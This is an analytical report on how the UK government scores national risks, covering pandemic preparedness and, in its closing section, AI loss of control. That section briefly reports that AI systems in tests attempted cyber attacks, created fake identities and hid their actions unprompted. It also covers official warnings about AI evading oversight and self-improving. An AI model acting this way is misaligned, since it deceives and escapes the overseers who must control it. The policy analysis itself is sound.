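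Panels of specialists from industry, charities, universities and government then review the department's work. Each panel has an independent chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The reviewers can add information, point out uncertainty and look for inconsistencies between scores. They mostly get involved after the department has committed to a scenario and a set of scores. The experiments on accountability suggest that by then people are more inclined to defend their work than to rethink it. The older guidance, though, encourages departments to consult experts while they are still writing the scenario.

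Throughout, the department is the *risk owner*, answerable for the assessment and for making sure that somebody has a plan.

The loss of drinking water had an impact score of 1, the lowest, in the government's 2025 risk matrix and has a 5 in the 2026 one. The government says it raised the score because further analysis found much larger effects on essential services than it had expected. According to BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), the risk now shares the most severe position with a pandemic. The government deserves credit for correcting the score. But Britain's water pipes can't have become so much more fragile in eighteen months, so the earlier assessment was either badly wrong or based on a much milder event, and expert review had not prevented this.

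How the Cabinet Office combines the seven scores may also have mattered. An average would play down a water failure that closed hospitals but did little harm to the environment or to Britain's relations abroad. In 2025 the government wrote only that it combined the scores. In the 2026 guide it says the most severe consequences drive the overall score, which is a better rule than averaging for a disaster that does most of its harm in one way.

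### Five years for a flood, two for an attack

For accidents and natural hazards, assessors look five years ahead. Suppose that a hazard has a chance p of happening in any one year, and that this chance stays the same whatever happened before. The chance of getting through five years without it is (1 − p)⁵, so the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − (1 − p)⁵

A hazard with an annual chance of 0.1 per cent has a five-year chance of about 0.5 per cent, which puts it in band 2. If the annual chance is 1 per cent, the five-year chance is about 4.9 per cent, near the top of band 3.

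The same formula can turn a published likelihood band back into an annual chance. "Disease X" is the World Health Organization's term for a future pandemic caused by an as yet unidentified pathogen. The 2026 edition rates its impact as catastrophic and its likelihood as 5 to 25 per cent, for a scenario in which up to half the population falls ill. That is an annual chance of 1.0 to 5.6 per cent, or one such pandemic every 18 to 98 years on average.

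The bands are this wide because the government wants to show very different risks on one chart, so each band covers chances about five times higher than the one before. The government says the top band starts at only 25 per cent because every risk on the list is fairly unlikely.

The period for attacks is two years, on the grounds that malicious threats change much faster. This is sensible, but the different periods make the likelihood scores misleading to compare. If a flood and a cyber attack each have a 0.3 per cent chance of happening in any year, the flood has a chance of about 1.5 per cent over five years and scores 3. The attack has a chance of about 0.6 per cent over two years and scores 2, so it looks less likely only because its period is shorter.

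Assessors also estimate the two percentages differently. For a hazard they use records, models and expert judgement. For an attack they judge the attacker's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability. Intent can't be counted the way past storms can, so hawkish bias can inflate the figure for an attack. The wide bands limit the effect of this bias, because an agency would have to overestimate an attack's likelihood at least fivefold to be sure of moving it up a band.

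### Disasters that go off the scale

The top impact level, level 5, includes every disaster with more than 1,000 deaths. Below it, the upper limit of each level is about five times that of the level before. If the government continued this pattern, level 5 would stop at 5,000 deaths, level 6 at 25,000, and so on. Covid-19 had killed some 211,000 people in Britain by January 2023, according to a House of Lords speech (Hansard, 2023). Covid-19 and the death of everyone in the country both score 5 on the real scale, but would score 8 and 11 on the extended one.

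Anyone who uses the matrix to set priorities could therefore misjudge which risks matter most. For example, a disaster with a 10 per cent chance of killing 2,000 people scores 4 for likelihood, while one with a 0.5 per cent chance of killing two million scores 2. Both score 5 for impact, so the first looks worse, even though it would cause 200 deaths on average and the second 10,000.

The defence that best fits the Cabinet Office's method is that the matrix sorts risks by the kind of planning they need. Under the older guidance, the most serious risks were likely to need specific plans, while milder ones could share a generic plan. A risk with an impact of 5 will probably get its own plan, so a higher score wouldn't change the kind of planning, although it might change how big a plan the department thought it needed.

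Considering only "reasonable" worst cases can also exclude the largest disasters before anyone has scored them. The government argues that this keeps planning proportionate, since a country that prepared for the worst imaginable version of everything would soon run out of money. But someone has to judge what is plausible, and they can be badly wrong. In the same Lords speech, the peer recalled being told that a coronavirus pandemic might cause up to 100 deaths.

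Even a sound scenario doesn't show how much worse the event could be. The worst epidemic may well be a thousand times worse than an ordinary bad one, whereas no rail crash is that much worse than an ordinary bad crash. If a department writes a moderate scenario for each, the two risks can still get the same scores.

Likelihood is hardest to estimate for events that have never happened. Suppose a disaster does not appear in fifty years of records. If its annual chance were 5.8 per cent, there would still be a 1 in 20 chance of fifty years passing without it, so by the usual statistical standard the record does not rule that figure out. Over five years, the chance would be about 26 per cent, which falls in the highest likelihood band. The record alone is therefore compatible with all five bands, and the score will depend on the assessors' theories about what could cause the disaster.

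The Cabinet Office acknowledges this problem by giving each score a confidence rating and drawing lines around each risk's position to show the range of uncertainty. It also argues that no assessment can identify every danger, and that general capabilities such as stockpiles and response teams will help whatever happens. Disease X shows that a pathogen nobody has seen can get an entry, but pandemics have a long history, and a completely new kind of danger has none.

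### Proposals for extreme risks

These limits matter most for *existential risks*, dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In October 2020 the House of Lords set up a committee on how the government assesses and plans for risks. Its members included Lord Rees, an astronomer who had helped found a Cambridge research centre on existential risk. The committee examined "severe and existential risks", according to the Science Media Centre's *Preparing for Extreme Risks*.

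In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee criticised the system as too centralised and secretive. It wanted the government to prepare better for dangers that Britain had never experienced (UK Parliament, *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks*). It mainly recommended spending less effort on forecasting separate risks and more on general preparedness (PreventionWeb, *Preparing for extreme risks*). That would help in many emergencies, but it would do little about a danger that the government has to prevent because nobody could cope with it afterwards.

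The Cabinet Office had meanwhile asked engineers to review its method in January 2021. Their report, the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, recommended using scenarios to explore uncertainty. A minister told the Lords in 2023 that both reviews had influenced the new classified assessment (Hansard, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*). The method is under review again. The Cabinet Office is considering using several scenarios for a risk and intends to apply the review's lessons from 2027.

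Several scenarios would show more of the range, but the government would also need higher impact levels, and probably a longer period, to bring existential risks onto the register. A danger with a 0.1 per cent annual chance has only a 0.5 per cent chance of striking within five years, but about a 10 per cent chance within a century. The entry test might also have to change, because a danger somewhat below its threshold of a 1 in 100,000 annual chance could still deserve attention. A danger at that threshold that would kill all 69 million or so people in Britain would mean about 690 deaths a year on average.

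A good argument against such changes is that tiny probabilities for unprecedented events are often little better than guesses, so with no top to the scale, a department could move the danger it cares most about up the list by imagining a large enough death toll. The present ceiling prevents that, but it also means that real differences in severity above the ceiling do not affect the score. A compromise would be to describe extreme scenarios in a separate document without ranking them, which is roughly what the government has done with dangers that develop slowly.

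### Chronic risks

The register covers only *acute risks*, which are discrete events that need an emergency response. The 2020 edition also included *chronic risks*, such as climate change, which do harm gradually over years, but the Cabinet Office left them out of the next edition. In its *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), the Cabinet Office explained that governments tend to deal with chronic risks by changing policy, and that it was setting up a separate way to assess them. The UK government published the resulting *Chronic Risks Analysis* in July 2025.

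The analysis lists 26 risks under seven themes. The risks include organised crime, antimicrobial resistance, dependence on global supply chains, and the use and capability of AI. One risk, the use of end-to-end encryption, has no published assessment because the government is still reviewing it.

None of the risks has a likelihood score. The government argues that percentages work less well for long-lasting dangers that affect whole systems. That is true of climate change, which is already under way, so there is no point in estimating the chance that it will begin in the next five years.

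The officials used *foresight* methods, which are structured ways of thinking about possible futures. They gathered research on the current state of each risk and held workshops on how it might develop. Then they mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another. They advise other organisations to pick several chronic risks, perhaps at random, write a short story in which the risks combine, and imagine the consequences over twenty years. In their example, criminals use AI to design ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), and companies can't find enough skilled staff to defend themselves.

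Exercises like this can reveal connections that nobody would notice on a chart, but they don't let a minister compare a chronic risk with a flood. Chronic risks could be scored under the older guidance, where the owner of a risk such as modern slavery wrote the scenario as an increase over a stated period and scored that increase.

The separate analysis of chronic risks also commits the government to less. The measures it lists may not be current policy, and ministers have promised a new edition only before the end of this Parliament, whereas departments update the acute risks continually. Owners of acute risks must now show at every update how chronic risks might contribute to them or make them worse. This helps connect the two lists, but a danger that grows for years and then causes a sudden emergency still has no obvious place in either.

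### Whether hazards get equal treatment

Hazards score at least as high as threats on the published chart. Five entries had the top impact rating, catastrophic, in the 2025 matrix: a civil nuclear accident, a radiation release from a site abroad, a failure of the national electricity network, a pandemic, and a large chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Only the attack requires an enemy, and water failure, which joined the top level in 2026, can also happen by accident. The longer assessment period raises the likelihood scores of hazards too. If British officials overrate their adversaries, the public scores show little sign of it.

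An outsider can't tell from the public register whether threats rank higher in the classified version that ministers read. To protect secrets, the Cabinet Office groups some of the most sensitive risks and plots only their average score on the public matrix. If one attack in a group scored 5 for impact and another scored 1, the public would see a 3. The public register also describes a conventional attack on the British mainland without placing it on the matrix.

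Risks with equal scores also don't get equal attention. Intelligence agencies already watch hostile states full time, while a department responsible for a hazard usually has many other things to do. Dangers without an enemy can still get funding. In the July 2026 announcement, the Cabinet Office mentioned both £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres and the largest home-defence exercise in decades. But the biosecurity money is part of a separate strategy, not the register.

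### What an entry obliges a department to do

A department that owns a listed risk has to:

- write the scenario, and estimate its likelihood and impact
- keep the assessment current and let outside experts review it
- consider how the event would affect vulnerable people
- lead the planning, the response and the recovery.

The Cabinet Office describes this "lead government department" system as an established way of working. The 2004 Act puts the duty to assess risks on Category 1 responders, most of which are local bodies. The government is reviewing the Act, but ministers think it is broadly fit for purpose.

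Nothing in the published method obliges a department to:

- spend money or assign staff to the risk
- make the event less likely
- reach a stated level of preparedness by a stated date
- answer a critic who thinks the score or the plan is wrong.

A department could therefore follow the method and still be unready. The government has begun to check for this. Its internal National Capabilities Assessment compares 23 response capabilities with what the worst-case scenarios would require. In 2026 it set up a function to red-team that assessment for the first time, with support from the Government Office for Science. The Cabinet Office has also promised independent panels on preparations for the largest crises, and it ran a pilot in December 2025.

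The red team examines whether departments could cope with the listed events, a more practical question than whether a score should be 3 or 4. But the assessment is internal, so Parliament and the public cannot see which departments did badly or what they did about it. A new Lords committee on national resilience is looking for gaps in the system and is due to report by 30 November 2026, according to the Hazards Forum (2026), which submitted evidence.

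## Pandemic influenza: a top-ranked risk and an unprepared state

A high place on the risk register did not make Britain ready for a pandemic in 2020. Officials had put pandemic influenza at or near the top of the list since the first public register in 2008, and from 2010 the government also counted it among its "tier 1" security risks, alongside international terrorism. The government had an influenza strategy and stockpiles of drugs and protective equipment, and it had held exercises. Yet after the first wave of Covid-19, Britain had the highest cumulative excess mortality (deaths above the usual number) in Europe, according to a House of Lords committee's 2021 report on extreme risks.

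### Two entries for new diseases

The 2017 register, the last edition before the pandemic, had one entry for pandemic influenza and another for "emerging infectious diseases", which included new coronaviruses. Officials thought the two risks were about equally likely but expected them to cause very different numbers of deaths.

| Entry in the 2017 register | Likelihood over five years | People with symptoms | Deaths |
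|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 4 out of 5 | up to half the population | 20,000 to 750,000 |
| Emerging infectious diseases | 4 out of 5 | several thousand | up to 100 |

By 18 November 2021, Britain had recorded 166,730 deaths from Covid-19, more than 1,600 times the upper estimate for an emerging infection. That estimate probably came from assuming that doctors would contain a new coronavirus after a few thousand cases, as they had contained Sars in 2003, although much worse outcomes were also plausible.

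In its first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry accepted that it was understandable for planners to put influenza first. The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 killed about 228,000 people in Britain, and the Inquiry still considers influenza the biggest predictable risk from any pathogen.

The Inquiry objected that the assessment had no scenario for any other disease on that scale. Sars and Mers, both caused by coronaviruses, had already made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. The news summary *UK Government 'failed' public leading to more deaths, Covid-19 inquiry finds* (2024) reports that the Inquiry called the omission a "fundamental error" by the health department and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that compiled the assessment.

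Officials had considered the danger before the disaster. In 2016 they held Exercise Alice, based on an imagined large outbreak of Mers in Britain. Its lessons included the need for clear rules on quarantine and self-isolation, instructions on protective equipment, and plans for collecting samples in the community. A year later the register still put the maximum number of deaths at 100. The government already had the evidence, just as Israel already had the missile reports that Colonel Kashi found in its files in 2003.

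### What the ranking led to

The government wrote its influenza strategy in 2011 and was still relying on it nine years later. The Inquiry found that it was outdated and hard to adapt, and that the government virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived.

In 2016 the government also tested its influenza plans in Exercise Cygnus, a large simulation that involved ministers, central and local officials, the health service, prisons and emergency planners. According to the report on the exercise, Britain's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

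Cygnus is better evidence than Covid-19 of how much the high ranking had improved Britain's preparations, because it tested the plans against the disease they were written for. It also undermines the defence that Britain had prepared well but for the wrong virus. Covid-19 deaths were within the range officials had given for influenza, so if Britain had been ready for its own influenza scenario, it should at least have had enough hospital capacity and protective equipment for an emergency of that size.

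Governments hold exercises to find faults, so a poor result does little harm if they then correct them. Karen Reddin, a lecturer in disaster management who took part in Cygnus, told the Lords committee that there was a "lack of will" to make corrections because the referendum on leaving the European Union and then Brexit took priority. She thought this might have contributed to the later shortage of spare hospital capacity and poor coordination between hospitals and social care. This is one participant's view, but other plans stalled too. In 2018 the government published a 48-page Biological Security Strategy with one page on how to carry it out. Another witness said officials had done "very little" of it by the time the pandemic began. In July 2019, six months before Britain confirmed its first cases, the government suspended the ministerial subcommittee that dealt with threats and hazards.

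Outsiders had little idea of these weaknesses. An index published in October 2019 ranked Britain second in the world for health security. In a debate recorded in Hansard, the chairman of the Lords committee recalled that the director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat had told the committee that other governments regarded the British risk assessment as a "gold standard". Public Health England did not publish the Cygnus report until late 2020.

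### Coping with a pandemic or stopping it

The Inquiry found five major flaws in how Britain assessed risks, according to a summary by NHS Providers (2024), which represents health-service organisations. Two were that officials relied too heavily on the influenza scenario and that they planned more for coping with a pandemic than for preventing its spread. Before 2020, officials had never rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or lockdowns.

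Planning for the effects of a disaster suits storms, because a government can shelter people from a storm but cannot make it smaller. It can make an epidemic much smaller. Suppose that each infected person infects R others, and that testing, isolation and other measures prevent a share c of those infections. Each case then leads to

R × (1 − c)

new cases. With R at 3 and no measures, one case would lead to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If the measures prevented half of all infections, the tenth round would have only about 58 cases. The outbreak would shrink if c were greater than 1 − 1/R, which is two-thirds in this example. Doubling the number of hospital beds, by comparison, lets a country treat only twice as many patients.

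Influenza spreads fast enough to make contact tracing difficult, so planners had some reason to concentrate on treating the sick. But once influenza became the model for every pandemic, nobody had to consider whether a disease that spread more slowly might be stopped.

The reasonable worst-case scenario may have made this harder to notice. It gave hospitals a level of harm to prepare for, such as the deaths of 2 per cent of those infected, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. Planners could easily treat that level of harm as fixed, although the government's actions would affect how many people became infected. Mark Sedwill, the country's most senior civil servant in early 2020, told the Inquiry that the government had been slow to act because it focused too much on how likely the worst case was.

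The Inquiry also thought that advisers had shared too many assumptions and that ministers had not challenged their advice enough. Its recommendations included bringing in experts from outside government to counter "groupthink", as reported in Pulse Today's *Overrun health service had no chance of coping with pandemic*. Teams of scientists, economists and social scientists would challenge official plans with "what if" questions. In 2017, such a team could have asked what would happen if the next pandemic were not influenza, using Exercise Alice as a starting point. The experiments on dissent suggest that a team like this will do more good if some of its members sincerely doubt the official scenario.

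The health department owned the risk and could stockpile drugs and run exercises for hospitals. But a pandemic may also close schools and businesses, which the department does not control. The Inquiry therefore wanted the government to stop relying on lead departments for emergencies that affect the whole country, and to put the Cabinet Office in charge of preparing for them.

### Secrecy without an enemy

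In 2021, the Lords committee had made a similar complaint about how the risk assessment was challenged. Nine expert groups reviewed parts of the classified assessment, but it was hard to find out who was on them. The chair of a partnership of scientific bodies that reviewed natural hazards said some members lacked the security clearance to check the whole process. After reading one version of the assessment, the committee concluded that much of it did not need to be secret.

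Planners have a good reason to keep attack scenarios secret, since publishing them might help an attacker, but that reason doesn't apply to natural epidemics. David Blagden, a specialist in international security, told the committee that secrecy about risks that involve no malicious intent prevented outsiders from challenging the assumptions behind their scores. Assessing attacks and epidemics together makes them easier to compare, but it can also subject epidemics to secrecy rules that only attacks need. If officials had published their reasons for expecting no more than 100 deaths from a new coronavirus, experts on Sars could have disputed them.

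The director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat told the committee that finding independent challenge was "probably our highest priority for the next round". The statistician Sir David Spiegelhalter proposed a red team for the classified assessment.

### Who pays to prepare

The committee also found that the Treasury discouraged spending on disasters that might never happen. It criticised *discounting*, the practice of giving future benefits less weight than present ones when judging whether a project is worth its cost. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former minister, thought discounting was unsuitable for insuring against rare disasters.

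Discounting is probably not the main reason Britain failed to prepare for a pandemic, though. Suppose a stockpile costs £c a year to maintain and would prevent £L of losses in a pandemic, which has a chance p of occurring in any year. The stockpile is worth keeping if

p × L > c

Discounting doesn't change this result, because the costs and expected benefits arise in the same years and shrink by the same proportion. It does weaken the case for an investment like a new laboratory, which costs a lot at the start and brings benefits over decades.

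Political incentives are a more convincing explanation. Spiegelhalter and his colleague Alexandra Freeman told the committee that no government has much incentive to prepare for a disaster that probably won't happen during its term. If a pandemic has a 2 per cent chance of starting in any year, a government that serves for five years has about a 90 per cent chance of leaving office without one, and its opponents can then say that it wasted any money it spent on preparing.

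The same should be true of a rare terrorist attack, but the committee thought the government treated security differently. It wrote that people working on national security and critical infrastructure strongly emphasized prevention, which led to funding in advance, and it urged the government to do the same for civil risks. The contrast supports the complaint that states neglect dangers without an enemy. But the presence of an enemy can't be the whole explanation, because critical infrastructure also has to survive floods and breakdowns. Its operators may find prevention easier to pay for because they can see their own assets deteriorating.

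Sir John Beddington, a former government chief scientific adviser, suggested giving the register its own budget and dividing it among the risks according to their positions on the matrix. This would fund the entries, which now come with no money, but it would also give departments a reason to exaggerate their scores, so the government would need much stronger independent review before adopting the idea.

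The committee proposed an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience, led by a Government Chief Risk Officer. The office would set standards, audit the government's preparations and record the lessons from exercises. It might have followed up on Cygnus when ministers turned to other matters. Some witnesses wanted a minister for resilience instead, but Letwin said such a minister would be "starved of funds" and never senior enough to win an argument with the chancellor and the prime minister.

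### Reforms since the Inquiry

In response to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, the UK government announced a review of national resilience in July 2024. It also set up a single cabinet committee for resilience, brought more outside challenge into the national risk assessment and designed a national programme of exercises. All four governments in the United Kingdom replied to the recommendations by the Inquiry's deadline of January 2025. An inquiry cannot make a government accept its recommendations, but a public deadline puts pressure on the government to reply.

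The government also no longer relies on influenza as its only model of a pandemic. The register now includes Disease X, and in June 2026 the UK Health Security Agency published its first assessment of health risks over the next five years, which includes a new coronavirus and a new strain of influenza. In the influenza scenario, more than half the population falls ill over two years and 4 per cent of them, about 1.4 million patients or more, need hospital care. Each scenario comes with a response and mitigation plan, according to the agency's *UKHSA publishes first Health Security Risk Assessment in boost to pandemic preparedness*.

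In November 2026, after a nine-month inquiry, another Lords committee, the National Resilience Committee, still found the country's emergency planning "out of date, underfunded and untested" (The National, *UK national emergency planning 'out of date, underfunded and untested'*, 2026). It thought Britain might be ready for widespread flooding or fuel shortages but could not handle several emergencies at once. Members were shocked to learn that the country imports 80 per cent of the active ingredient for penicillin from China and that its last antibiotics factory closed in 2025. A government could discover either weakness without predicting which disease would come next.

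The Cabinet Office replied that it had invested more than £1 billion in pandemic security, according to London Business News' *'Britain is dangerously exposed'*. This partly addresses the charge of underfunding, but pandemic funding alone will not make plans for simultaneous emergencies work.

The 2026 committee asked for a cabinet minister solely responsible for resilience, a remedy that the 2021 committee had thought inadequate. It also wanted a chief resilience officer with the rank of permanent secretary, the highest in a department, and an annual statement from the prime minister. That statement would partly meet Letwin's objection. A resilience minister may lose arguments over money, but a prime minister who has to report on preparations every year has a reason to intervene.

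### Risk officers and decisions

The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, published *Risk management in government* on 18 November 2026, two days after the Lords report. The number of chief risk officers in government had more than doubled in a decade, but 58 per cent of the risk professionals the auditors polled said they were usually brought into a decision too late to shape it. The auditors found limited evidence that risk professionals' advice had changed major decisions or an organisation's direction, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

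The poll alone would be weak evidence, because specialists in any field may feel that their superiors should consult them sooner. The auditors' search for changed decisions is stronger evidence, but it could have missed advice that made officials drop a bad idea before it became a formal proposal. The study covered fraud, failed projects and staff shortages as well as national emergencies, so it is only indirect evidence about the register.

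Even so, it suggests that a new title may not give risk officers influence. Leaders of risk teams were often too junior to attend the meetings where senior officials made decisions. Only 47 per cent of those polled said that their department's stated *risk appetite*, the amount of risk it is willing to accept, affected its decisions. In June 2026 most departments reported that most of their main risks were above the level they had said they would tolerate.

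The auditors also described a failure at the British Library. Like the participants in Cygnus, the library had correctly identified a problem, in its case the danger from outside companies' growing access to its computer systems. Attackers got in before it made the changes it had planned.

The National Audit Office said departments had made progress, mostly in their tools, frameworks and processes, but that these would not be enough unless departments also used them to set priorities and allocate money. A better scoring method for the national register could also fall short if departments did not use it for those decisions.

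### Britain without a register

Defenders of the register can argue that Britain would have been even less prepared without it. Influenza had a high impact score, and it got a strategy, stockpiles and a national exercise. New coronaviruses had a low impact score, and nobody had rehearsed tracing and isolating contacts on the scale that Covid-19 required. This difference suggests that the scores may have affected how officials prepared.

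But the scores may not have caused the difference. Officials already feared influenza because of its history, and that fear could have led them both to score it highly and to build the stockpiles. If so, they would have bought much the same drugs without a register. Their mistake about coronaviruses may even have done more damage because it was in an official document. A local planner who read that a new infection might cause up to 100 deaths would have had little reason to prepare for more.

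Severe space weather is a better test of the register, because officials had no such disaster in living memory to prompt them. The largest recorded solar storm struck in 1859, before power grids or satellites existed. The government added the risk to the register in 2011 and has since built up the Met Office's ability to forecast it, according to a March 2026 National Audit Office press release, *Government has more to do to boost the UK's resilience*. The Met Office's forecasting centre cost about £6.7 million in 2025–26, and the government has committed about £300 million to a European mission to monitor the sun.

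This spending is easy to justify. A 2022 estimate put the economic cost of a severe storm at £9 billion. If the chance of one were 1 per cent a year, the expected loss would be £90 million a year, and the forecasting centre would pay for itself by preventing about 7 per cent of that loss. We can't credit the register with all of this spending, because scientists and the power industry might have asked for better forecasts anyway. But the government did spend money on a hazard that few voters think about and no hostile state causes.

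It made less progress on preparing everyone else to use the forecasts. The auditors found that responsibilities were still unclear, although the science department had formally taken over coordination in December 2025. In its 2021 strategy, the government made twelve broad commitments without estimating their cost or saying how much damage it would accept. By March 2026, fifteen years after space weather was added to the register, the government still hadn't held a full simulation with local emergency services.

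## AI loss of control in the UK's risk system

Britain's public risk documents treat artificial intelligence mainly as a slow pressure on society and a tool for attackers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps a separate list that includes the possibility of people losing control of an AI system. Where this risk is listed affects who plans for it and who would take charge in an emergency.

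### AI in the national documents

The UK government's Chronic Risks Analysis of July 2025 has a four-page entry on AI, which focuses on *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models. The harms it lists include biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, unemployment, lower tax revenue, easier cyber attacks and help with designing biological weapons. The entry doesn't name loss of control or misalignment. The closest it comes is an unexplained phrase in its definition about advances "outpacing safety measures". It also mentions a possible arms race between countries, but only because a race could make it harder to agree on how to manage AI's misuse.

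Officials already knew about the danger. According to the House of Lords Library, Britain had signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, in which governments warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The entry lists the government's AI Security Institute as a mitigation but leaves out loss of control, which is one of the problems the institute studies.

In its guide to the 2026 National Risk Register, the UK government still classes AI as a chronic risk. As an example of how AI affects acute risks, it says that AI makes cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. None of the new entries the guide describes covers an AI system escaping its operators' control. Defence Online (2026) likewise reported the July update as a response to AI-assisted cyber attacks, among other dangers. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation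 Report* (2026), published the same day, adds concerns about deepfakes, jobs and social trust.

In theory, the rule that links chronic risks to acute ones could bring loss of control into the assessment of cyber attacks. But the Chronic Risks Analysis, which a risk owner would consult, contains plenty about criminals using AI and nothing about AI acting against its operators' wishes.

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next national register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis replied for the Cabinet Office on 25 February that the register treated AI as a chronic risk and that the science department's own AI Risk Register included loss-of-control scenarios (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He did not say whether the next national register would include them, and he did not describe them or give their scores. The department's list may help the department,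 but councils, hospitals and power companies use the national register to plan, and they can't prepare for scenarios they haven't seen.

### Who is responsible

The science department has most of the expertise. Its AI Security Institute, which the government launched in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models, often before their release. One of its teams designs ways to stop AI systems from undermining human control, for example by having people check actions that an automatic monitor has flagged. Another funds research on *alignment*, the problem of making systems do what people intend. According to Eastern Eye, AI systems in recent tests attempted cyber attacks, created fake identities and hid their actions, all without being told to.

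The department also set up a Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023. It works with the institute to coordinate efforts to make AI-related harm less likely and less severe, and its remit includes loss of control.

The Cabinet Office coordinates the response to major emergencies. Its COBR Directorate, named after the briefing rooms where ministers meet in a crisis, dates from 2025 and combines long-term planning with crisis response. Under the usual rule, the science department would probably lead in an AI emergency, with the directorate's support. But an AI system could disrupt hospitals, banks and power supplies at the same time, and the Covid-19 Inquiry warned against leaving emergencies that affect the whole country to one department.

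An MP asked how the government coordinated preparations for AI loss of control across departments. According to Parallel Parliament, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied on 5 March 2026 that the AI Security Institute was researching the subject and that its Alignment Project would distribute up to £27 million for further research. He added that the government would legislate where the evidence showed serious gaps. He did not mention any plan for responding to an incident, or the Central AI Risk Function, whose purpose is coordination. The government may have a secret plan, but research is only part of the preparedness the MP had asked about.

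The institute may also be slow to hear about incidents. Later that month an MP asked how it received systematic information about incidents with autonomous systems in critical infrastructure. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan pointed to its close collaboration with AI developers. Developers can report what they find in their own tests, but they may not know that a customer's system has misbehaved in a power station. Narayan's answer did not mention power station operators as partners.

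### Warnings and pledges

Sir Ken McCallum gave the danger unusual prominence by raising it in MI5's threat update on 16 October 2025, a speech normally about spies and terrorists. He spoke of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He called this a potential future risk and said he was not forecasting a Hollywood film scenario, but he thought MI5, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the AI Security Institute should already be thinking hard about how to defend the country against it.

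Members of the House of Lords used the speech to press ministers. One peer based a debate on it in January 2026. Later that month, another quoted it alongside the AI Security Institute's warning of a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" in the worst case, according to Westminster Brief. McCallum had made the subject respectable, but MI5 does not run emergency planning, and the speech did not commit any department to a plan.

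The government already had advice on what a plan would need. RAND Europe, which it had commissioned to study the problem, published *Strengthening emergency preparedness and response for AI loss of control incidents* in July 2025. According to the House of Lords Library's summary, RAND's researchers wanted governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They said developers would need procedures for reporting a suspected incident to the right people and containing it quickly. They also said governments should consider requiring developers to report incidents, and should protect employees who speak out.

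Two departments that define an emergency differently may disagree about whether it has begun. In February 2026 an MP asked the science department how it defined loss of control and whether other departments used the same definition. Narayan's reply, published by Parallel Parliament, opened with the same general statement about novel risks as his answer on preparedness.

Narayan went further in a speech on 12 October 2026. He said the government would prepare better for serious incidents involving autonomous AI and examine how organisations could report "near misses". He also told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control. According to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, objected that the announcement contained "no new regulatory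 power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Little was indeed settled, and ministers were still considering compulsory reporting more than a year after RAND had suggested it.

The most direct warning came from the directors of the government's own AI Security Institute, in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (29 November 2026). They were "highly uncertain", but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their view that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

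The directors were particularly concerned about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. They warned that signs of it might appear only after it had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the institute had also measured the length of cyber tasks AI systems could complete on their own, which was doubling every eight months in earlier measurements and in under five months by February. Fast progress at hacking does not prove that people will lose control, but a plan the government revises every few years could quickly go out of date.

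Burnham had the letter published the next day and told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". He announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he would chair, and proposed an international agreement for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain would lead in 2027. As set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four aims:

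- people can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- the public benefits from AI, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

Most of the domestic measures in the same statement were about hacking. Burnham ordered a review of every department's cyber defences after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, promised to pass a cyber security bill and said a National Cyber Action Plan would follow on 9 December. An AI system that was out of control would have to break into other organisations' computers much as a criminal does, so better defences would help against it, but they would not establish who could order a developer to shut it down.

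### The effect of calling it a threat

A register entry would first have to classify loss of control as a hazard or a threat, and this choice would change its score, because the two have different assessment periods. Suppose that the chance of a serious incident is 2 per cent in any year:

| Classification | Calculation | Chance | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard, over five years | 1 − 0.98⁵ | 9.6 per cent | 4 |
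| Threat, over two years | 1 − 0.98² | 4.0 per cent | 3 |

The danger is the same in both rows. Any constant annual chance between about 1.0 and 2.5 per cent would produce the same one-point difference.

An accidental loss of control is by definition a hazard, but people who take the danger seriously often describe it as a threat. In a PoliticsHome article, a parliamentarian who planned a bill to ban superintelligent AI, meaning AI that could outperform people at all mental tasks, called such a system "a threat actor in its own right". If officials accepted that description, they would assess the danger over the two-year period used for threats, which could make it look less likely.

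The shorter period is used because attacks change quickly, and so does AI. But a short period leaves out most of a growing danger. Suppose the annual chance starts at 0.5 per cent and doubles every year, reaching 8 per cent in the fifth year. The total chance is about 1.5 per cent over two years and about 15 per cent over five. The best solution is probably to keep the five-year period and revise the score more often than every five years, which departments can already do.

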